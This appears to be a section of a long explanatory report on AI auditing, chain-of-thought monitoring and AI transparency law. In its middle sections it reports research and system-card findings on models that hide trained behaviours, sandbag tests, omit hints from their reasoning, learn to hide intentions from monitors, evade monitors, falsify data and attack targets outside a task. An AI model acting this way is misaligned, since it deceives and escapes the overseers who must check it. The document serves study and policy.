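AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, tests whether the tools help someone find a fault. The researchers trained 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, into 56 versions of an open model, and also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses about what was hidden. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

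| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Many answers with the opening words already supplied | 51.6% |
| Activations pushed towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internal workings. A second AI helped by writing a wide range of prompts for these tools. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit overall. Pushing activations towards honesty did harm because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on false leads.

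There were exceptions. One group of models was biased against AI regulation, and the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 of 16 when it could feed the model many raw texts. In another case, the autoencoder showed features connected with programming contests, a good clue that the model was cheating on programming tests, but the agent never worked out what the clue meant. Sheshadri and colleagues used one of Anthropic's smaller models as the agent. A more capable one might have understood the clue, so interpretability tools may do better as agents improve.

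In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to hide their abilities during tests, and a team of human auditors tried to tell them apart from harmless ones. The auditors got most of the models wrong. A detector that read the models' activations correctly flagged one of the models that were hiding their abilities, but it also raised false alarms over harmless quirks, such as frequent double negatives, which the first team had added to confuse it.

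### Why a planted fault may be easier to find

When researchers plant a fault in an AI model, they have a known answer to check against, as airports do when they add fake weapons to X-ray images. Airports can copy real weapons, but nobody knows what a serious accidental fault would look like inside an AI model, so researchers can't tell whether their planted faults resemble one.

Many of the models used in these tests probably don't resemble models trained in the ordinary way. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by giving a finished model brief extra training on a single subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models made this way. They compared each model's activations with those of the original on unrelated text, and the difference was often enough to reveal the subject of the extra training.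 They concluded that these traces are artificially strong, because ordinary training mixes many subjects and aims.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They trained small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food, or to bring up submarines in conversations about the military. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk would show it about equally often. They then tried to find the quirks with four interpretability methods, including the Jacobian lens.

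One of these methods uses an activation oracle, an AI model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk about 41% of the time on average across the directly trained models. The figure was about 11% when the researchers instead worked the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how an accidental fault might arise. The ranking of the other training methods changed from one quirk to the next. A tool's score may therefore depend as much on how someone planted the fault as on how good the tool is.

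The most successful methods also needed the original model for comparison, but an auditor looking for an accidental fault often has no version known to be free of it. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of their main results. The tests used small models with harmless quirks, and larger models might be easier or harder to read.

A model's fault is also easier to find when its outputs mention it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted biases. The more often a model's outputs mentioned its bias, the more often auditors who saw only those outputs found it, a strong correlation of 0.79 (1 would be perfect). Auditors most need to look inside a model for faults that its outputs don't mention.

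One result from Gurnee and colleagues comes closer to an accidental fault. Other researchers had trained a model on documents about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then rewarded it for its results on such tasks. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had directly trained. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to this model, it showed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's answers to ordinary programming requests. But these words already appeared after the document training, before any reward training. The lens may have picked up traces of the planted documents rather than the wider misbehaviour that grew out of them.

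The difference matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose that 10% of models have a serious hidden fault, and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If they catch 60% of such faults, the chance that a model with a clean audit still has one is

0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4%

If they catch 60% of planted faults but only 10% of accidental ones, the chance is about 9%, and they have learned almost nothing from the audit. Tests on planted faults can't show which of these is closer to the truth.

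### What an outside auditor needs

Most outsiders can only send a commercial model messages and read its replies. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this isn't enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who has the weights can attack the model more effectively, examine its activations and retrain it. She can also see how a fault might have arisen and decide what to test if she has the developer's documents and training data.

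*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for access to a system's outputs alone, which it treats as the minimum for any informative audit. Outputs show how a system behaves regardless of its internal workings, and sharing only outputs avoids some of the risks of sharing more. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since the minimum access needed for an informative audit can still be insufficient.

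In AuditBench, tools for reading the model's internal workings did worse than the best tools that used only its outputs, but those tools needed unusual control over the model's inputs. They let the agent make the model continue raw text, write the user's messages or begin an answer with words the agent chose. Companies often don't allow all of this in the products they sell, so an auditor with an ordinary customer account might do no better than the agent that could only chat.

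Permission to retrain a model can be even more useful. In the sandbagging experiment, Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of every model that was hiding it. Some harmless models also improved, so the method couldn't reliably distinguish them from the sandbagging ones. An auditor who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need that distinction. If the developer lets her retrain the model, she can measure what it can do afterwards without understanding any of its features.

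## Tests of reading an AI model's written reasoning

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought in more or less ordinary language, so an overseer can read it without interpreting the model's internal features. Developers now use other AI models, called monitors, to read these texts and flag signs of misbehaviour. How much a monitor can catch depends on how closely the text follows what the model is doing.

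### Why a model may have to think in text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model needs its written reasoning as working memory when a task is hard. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information upwards through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it down and then reads it.

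Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer can perform one step of an argument. A plan with 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, needs at least ten passes through the layers, so the model has to write down intermediate results at least nine times. Real layers don't divide their work so neatly, but they have a similar limit. If sabotaging a company takes that much planning, some of the model's plan has to go through the text it writes.

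Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a model's propensity to think out loud when it doesn't have to. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, though some of these hacks may have been simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. The propensity can disappear if, for instance, a model learns that someone is monitoring its reasoning. The necessity should last longer, but it will weaken as models learn to do more of their reasoning within their layers.

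Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write down only the innocent part of its reasoning and do the rest in its activations. It could also give words private meanings, although models learn from so much human writing that they tend to use words in the usual way. Some dangerous actions need hardly any reasoning. The researchers therefore warn that an innocent chain of thought is not strong evidence that a model is safe if the model could have done the task without writing out its reasoning.

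### Hints that models used without saying so

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. For example, a model might answer C to a chemistry question, but switch to A when the researchers add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If its chain of thought works through the chemistry without mentioning the professor, it has left out what changed the answer.

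Models also change their answers at random, and Chen and colleagues corrected for this. Suppose researchers add a hint to 100 questions with four options each, and the model switches to the hinted option on 40 questions and to one of the other two options on 10. Those 10 random switches average 5 per option, so about 5 of the switches to the hinted option were probably random too, and the hint accounts for about 35. If the model mentions the hint in 10 of the 40 cases, its corrected rate of mentioning the hint is 10/35, or about 29%.

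On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. When the hint came with a statement that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

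In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model on questions where it earned rewards for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six versions of the experiment it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Copying a professor's answer takes almost no working memory, so these experiments mainly measure a model's propensity to disclose its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites evidence that models do reveal their reasoning when a task is hard enough to require the text. The low rates are therefore weak evidence about elaborate plots, but they are much more worrying for simple faults, such as a bias against some loan applicants, which a model can act on without planning.

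Planted hints are also artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar problems with ordinary questions. One sign of these problems is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and justifies it with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models had fewer problems than other models, but still had some. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that also found reasoning models substantially more faithful, meaning that their written reasoning better reflected how they reached their answers.

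Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

| What goes wrong | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification | Add a hint and check whether the text mentions it |
| Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Change or cut the text and check whether the answers get worse as expected |
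| The exact wording carries hidden content | Reword the text and check whether the model does worse |

A model could mention every hint and still hide content in its choice of words, so a single score for faithfulness can be misleading.

### How much a monitor can catch

An overseer may be able to detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning even if that reasoning is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 tests of this ability. In each, a monitor tries to determine a fact about a model's behaviour that the researchers can check, such as whether it cheated on a coding task.

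The score combines two rates:

score = (share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72, the product of the two rates. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work. This scoring method avoids the problem with OpenAI's trial of an automatic reviewer on the Hugging Face transcripts, in which flagging every action would have looked like success.

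Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Monitoring also worked better when models reasoned for longer. Exceptions included a test of whether models adjust their answers to please the user, where monitorability was very low.

Chen and colleagues found that the less candid texts were longer, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's result. But OpenAI compared models at different levels of reasoning effort, whereas Chen and colleagues compared texts that did and didn't mention a hint. A hard question could lead a model to write more and not mention the hint, even if more reasoning effort would make the model easier to monitor.

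Designers can choose a smaller model that reasons for longer. OpenAI found that such a model can be about as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly, and easier to monitor. It needs more computing power and may give slightly worse results, a trade-off OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Another option, which needs less computing power, is to ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything "sketchy", and read its reasoning about that. This reasoning gave the monitor more information than the model's reply did.

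### Rewards for clean-looking reasoning

If a model's training score includes a penalty for suspicious reasoning, the model can raise its score by behaving better or by no longer writing down its intentions. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that models trained this way could learn to hide their intentions and keep misbehaving, so that someone reading their reasoning would get no warning.

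Designers should therefore keep the chain of thought away from the graders that set a model's rewards. Monitors can still read it, as long as their verdicts don't feed back into training. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, a post by OpenAI staff, confirms that the company aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning.

Companies have found this difficult. The same post disclosed that OpenAI had accidentally shown graders the chains of thought of several of its models. Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward system while training three of its models, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that the error went undetected for a long time.

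OpenAI accidentally graded written reasoning during reinforcement learning, but found no clear loss of monitorability as a result. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts this finding, but shows how a serious effect could escape measurement. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model had mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader had penalized only those attempts, or 15 in every million overall. That would be too few to change an average score, but in a very large training run it might be enough to teach the model not to mention the desire. Redwood estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the training had suppressed something of this kind.

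Graders can also influence a model's written reasoning indirectly. A model uses many of the same weights to write its reasoning and its answers, so training it to give agreeable answers may make its reasoning more agreeable too. Korbak and colleagues add that showing the chain of thought to users would let them report problems, but might push companies to train models to write reasoning that looks safe. They made no recommendation either way. Unusually, showing this record to more people could make it less truthful, which is a good reason to give auditors access that the public doesn't have.

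Avoiding all training on reasoning also has a drawback, since some forms of such training might make models reason more safely. Korbak and colleagues accept that a developer could reasonably trade a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement in behaviour. However, it is difficult to know that behaviour has improved once the evidence has become harder to read.

### GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI published the study *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. It tests whether a model can follow a rule about its reasoning text, such as using only lowercase letters, while working on a problem. A model that can't follow such rules would probably also struggle to hide its reasoning from a monitor.

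This reassurance was out of date six months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), published with the model, compares texts of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. Among texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the rule 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%.

Astra was also harder to monitor when nobody asked it to hide anything. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, which accounts for most of the difference from Sol. The gap largely closed on several tests when OpenAI compared longer texts, but it remained on a few, including one that used health questions with a patient's opinion as the hint. The hint changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning read as if Astra had reached them independently. Astra's final answers on this test acknowledged the hint more often than Sol's did, so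 a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed some of the evidence.

OpenAI also told Astra to evade monitors. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. But Astra almost never evaded a specialised monitor for one set of sabotage tests when that monitor saw the full record, including Astra's actions. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a hard task inside unrelated text, which fits the working-memory argument.

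These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence that it can do so than that it tends to. However, according to the system card, Astra in some cases tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew about the monitor, while Sol did not.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it judged the model's behaviour to be better. When it replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. A less monitorable model might get fewer flags just because the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour. For that to explain the whole difference, the monitor would have to catch Astra's serious misbehaviour less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for actions as visible as deleting someone's data, but more plausible for subtle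 deception.

Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during training, and the cause is still uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that graders put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. If that is right, keeping graders away from the text is not enough to keep it informative. In late 2025, OpenAI had examined two large training runs and found little loss of monitorability, but warned that larger runs might differ.

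Astra gained more control over its written reasoning and also became better at solving problems without writing any. The system card mentions tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks Astra can do without written reasoning may be about ten times as long as before. This is arguably more worrying than Astra's ability to follow rules about capital letters, because a model's need to write out its reasoning was supposed to be the more dependable reason to trust the text.

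Journalists reported that Astra might use a "looped" design, which runs information through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes the next token. Such a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has not clearly confirmed the reports, and says it is quite confident that changes to the design didn't cause the increase in control. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

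TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) describes a public dispute between Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Greenblatt called Astra's silent problem-solving extremely concerning, while Pachocki feared that "confused reporting" would start a race towards models that nobody can monitor. A year earlier, both had signed a paper by Korbak and colleagues that warned about such designs.

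Results from other companies are less dramatic. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic found slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier Mythos model. Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon after allowing for length, but described the model as harder to monitor than its predecessors. The companies use different measures, so their figures can't show whose models are easiest to monitor.

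OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit, which it doesn't state, unless it has other ways to show that its models behave well. One of these is reading the model's activations, which would bring back the difficulties of interpreting features.

### Models that recognise a test

The written reasoning can also show that a model suspects it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's engine software kept no such record for inspectors to read. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from about 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. They also found that models misbehaved less when they believed they were being tested, which fits Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in the blackmail experiment.

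Newer measurements are higher, though they come from different tests. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo tested Astra for three days before its release, using scenarios designed to tempt it into deception. In 41.1% of samples, Astra wrote that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo used the older GPT-5.5 for comparison because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

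In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because there was so much evaluation awareness and so little time.

A model's suspicion that its environment is fake can make it look worse as well as better. The AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulated network where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered that the network might be fake, and may have attacked only because it believed that nobody could be hurt. This is only partly reassuring, because in earlier incidents models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real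 environment as simulated before attacking real targets.

OpenAI tried to account for evaluation awareness by looking only at replayed tasks where neither model had written anything suggesting it suspected a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. However, the check excludes only tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion. Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol, and it may have recognised some of the remaining tests without mentioning it.

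## What AI developers disclose and what the law requires

Outsiders know about GPT-6 Astra's tendency to treat situations as tests mainly because OpenAI chose to publish a long document about the model. Some developers publish far less, and until January 2026 no American law required AI developers to explain how they guard against catastrophes.

### Thirteen companies, 100 questions

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies on transparency if they build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which seems to be the latest edition, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about the company and its main model, with one point for each yes. Of the questions, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and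 electricity, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and what the company does about misuse.

The researchers invited 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven agreed. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents. An AI agent helped them search and often found information they had missed, but it also returned irrelevant material. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then dispute its score or disclose more, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points, partly through new disclosures.

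The final scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and the image company Midjourney. The average was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024.

The scores behind that fall are not directly comparable, because both the questions and the companies changed. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers deliberately made several harder. In earlier years a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities in very broad terms, but now it has to list the ones it specifically trained for. The four newly included companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49 and the fall roughly half as large.

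Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted submitted reports, down from 74% a year earlier. Some of the decline is real. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much electricity it had used to train its model, but not in 2025.

A company gets a high score by answering the questions, so it can score well without being safe or even easy to inspect. A chart of which teams work on the model earns as many points as the results of risk tests. The scorers mostly have to take a company's word for what it discloses. On some questions, a company can earn the point by saying that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. IBM estimates that it spent about $10 million on the model behind its record score, so its openness is a poor guide to what a company with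 a far more expensive model would reveal. Wan and colleagues note that the models thought to have used the most computing power come from the developers who disclose the least about how much they used.

The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26, although anyone can download their models. The weights don't show what data went into a model, and neither company earned a point for describing who uses its model or how it monitors for problems after release. But open weights count for only one of the 100 questions, which understates their value to an auditor. An auditor can retrain DeepSeek's model without permission but can't do the same with Anthropic's Claude 4, even though Anthropic scored higher.

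The companies disclosed little of the information that bears most directly on safety. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Only three published evidence about how well their safeguards work. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell how much a good score reflects memory. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about abilities than risks because impressive abilities help sell a model and disclosing risks may help someone sue them.

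### What one prompt uses

Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the main facts about the energy and water used to build their models or the carbon emitted in the process. IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the most.

Meta reported two figures for the carbon emissions from training its model, 1,999 tons and zero. The first is based on the electricity grids that supplied its data centres. The second accounts for the clean electricity Meta bought to match its consumption. Both can follow accepted accounting rules, but the first is closer to what power stations emitted during training.

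When companies don't disclose their models' energy use, people rely on guesses. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni et al., 2025) traces one of these, a claim often repeated by journalists that a ChatGPT query uses 3 watt-hours of electricity, ten times as much as a Google search. The claim combined Google's 2009 estimate for a search with a 2023 remark by the chairman of its parent company, who said that an exchange with a language model probably *costs* ten times as much. The paper also examines traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. In May 2025, 84% of the use it examined went to models with no environmental disclosure. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical chatbot users, but the models they use most come from the same well-known companies.

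Google was one of two developers that published detailed figures in the summer of 2025. It reported in August that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. Google counted the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and overheads such as cooling. It left out training, the networks that carry the prompt and the user's own device. The water figure excludes what power stations consume, and the carbon figure is lower because it accounts for Google's purchases of clean electricity. These are medians for text prompts, so they are a poor guide to long tasks, pictures or video, which may use far more.

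The French developer Mistral had published a life-cycle study of its Mistral Large 2 model a month earlier. The study put the total for training and 18 months of use at 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water. A single answer of 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words, accounted for 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water, excluding the user's device. Mistral didn't say how much electricity this took, or how much of the total came from training.

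Mistral's carbon figure per answer is 38 times Google's, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Google did not give the length of its median answer and the companies counted different things. Google's energy figure, for example, would have been 0.10 watt-hours instead of 0.24 if it had counted only its AI chips while they were actively working.

Including training energy could change the figure much more. Suppose a company uses 50 gigawatt-hours (50 billion watt-hours) to train a model. Each prompt's share of that energy is 0.05 watt-hours if the model answers a trillion prompts before the company retires it, but 0.5 watt-hours if it answers only 100 billion.

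| What the figure counts | Watt-hours per prompt |
|---|---|
| Active AI chips only | 0.10 |
| All the equipment Google counted | 0.24 |
| The same, plus training spread over a trillion prompts | 0.29 |
| The same, plus training spread over 100 billion prompts | 0.74 |

The first two rows are Google's figures, and the last two add an invented figure for training energy. The highest total is more than seven times the lowest, though the prompt and the machines are the same. The carbon figure also depends on the choice of method. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, using 0.24 watt-hours would emit about 0.1 grams of carbon dioxide, three times what Google reported.

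A company that wants to look clean can therefore choose a narrow boundary and still publish an accurate figure. Readers could correct for this if they knew the energy used in training and the number of prompts, but companies rarely publish either. Wan and colleagues made the same complaint about figures for an average query, and found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Total energy use matters most for the climate, and it can rise even as each prompt uses less. Google said its median prompt used one thirty-third of the energy it had a year earlier, yet its data centres, which also do work other than AI, used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023.

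### Three state laws

California's SB 53, the first US law of its kind, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

In California, a large AI developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These involve more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a report on the model's abilities, limits and risk assessment results. Every three months, it must send the state a summary of the risks from its own use of its models, which would include the kind of internal testing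 that went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists these duties along with protection for employees who report serious risks.

SB 53 is a reduced version of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the legislature left out SB 1047's requirements for yearly independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, as well as its fines for a first violation of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power. New York has since adopted the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois has adopted both the deadline and the audits.

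| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

The RAISE Act's reporting deadline starts when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can't delay its report by prolonging its investigation. Large developers must also register with the state. National Law Review reports that New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and that the state's attorney general set up a special AI enforcement unit in November 2026. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

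In Illinois, auditors will check once a year whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The state's emergency agency and attorney general will receive the full audit, and the public will see a redacted summary, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes the three laws as a national framework in practice, because they apply to almost any major developer whose models people in those states can use.

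State AI laws may not last. President Trump has ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge those he considers too burdensome, and has urged Congress to override them. There was no sign that the administration had sued any state over such a law when AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* appeared, shortly before Illinois's governor signed SB 315.

### An incident that didn't count

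SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, probably the best-known AI incident of the law's first year. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called that a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the gap. If a company loses control of a model or someone steals the model's weights, the event counts only if it kills or injures somebody. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. If a model deceives its developer, that can count without any injury, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. If agents break into another company's computers and hurt nobody, the incident can easily fall outside all of these categories.

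This definition leaves out most near misses, which were the most useful warnings before Three Mile Island and the Lion Air crash. Legislators had a reason to set a high threshold for reporting, since a state office that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss a serious one.

Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that federal law requires listed companies to tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to them, and that every state has rules on leaks of personal data. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may not have to tell anyone if there was no leak, no customer was injured and investors weren't affected.

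### Documentation in Europe

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A developer that never measured energy consumption may estimate it from the computing power used. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, includes a form for reporting the energy used in training. For everyday use, the form covers only the amount of computation in a standard test, which a reader can't convert to electricity use without knowing the hardware.

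Developers give the documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The public has no right to see it, but does get a summary of the training data. In the American greenhouse gas programme, emissions fell after companies' figures were published, but not while companies reported only to the regulator. Requiring AI developers to report energy use only to regulators may therefore do little by itself to make them use less, though the figures could help officials write a later rule.

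The Act also requires developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" to test them for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The AI Office has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

Companies that signed the code of practice scored slightly higher on the transparency index than those that didn't. The code is very unlikely to have caused much of the difference, because it came out in July 2025 and the index assessed models that companies had chosen as their flagships in May. More open companies were probably more willing to sign.

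### Trust but verify

The idea behind SB 53 comes from a report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. In that report, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025) proposed an approach it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Scott Singer and a dozen co-authors wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace after the law's first year, explains the reasoning behind that approach.

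Governments face what Singer and his co-authors call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule written today may soon require the wrong precautions, but if lawmakers wait until they are sure which ones are right, people may come to harm in the meantime. Under SB 53, companies choose their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies are then supposed to check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better laws.

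*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three state laws and reaches a similar view. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The institute generally favours free markets, so its support suggests that the approach appeals to people who would oppose stricter regulation, though critics might take it as a sign that the laws require too little.

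So far California has trusted AI companies more than it has checked what they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law gives nobody a systematic way to check whether a company is complying. The attorney general has to rely on press reports, tips from employees and their own suspicions. The Carnegie report says the approach empowers government bodies to verify industry's claims, but it also concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and fuller reports of serious incidents, and that the state will have to prepare for AI systems that do AI research by themselves.

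Few people can do this checking, and companies compete to hire them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer went to the California office that receives the incident reports.

California has begun to set up independent AI audits. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed one law that creates a framework for them and another that sets up a state register of auditors with standards for their independence. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes one of the sponsors as saying that industry should not "grade its own homework". *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November the state recommended further legislation, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers.

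The usefulness of audits depends on what auditors check and who pays them. An Illinois auditor will check whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. If developers choose and pay their auditors, they will have the same influence over those auditors that polluting plants in Gujarat had over theirs before a central fund took over the payments. Auditors will also need access to the model, not just to documents about it.

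### The case that this is paperwork

Critics can argue that the state laws will change what companies write more than what they do. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* observes that much of SB 53 requires what the big developers already said they were doing. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a company that already publishes the required information in the document accompanying each model has met the duty to publish a transparency report. The law sets no particular standard for the contents. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

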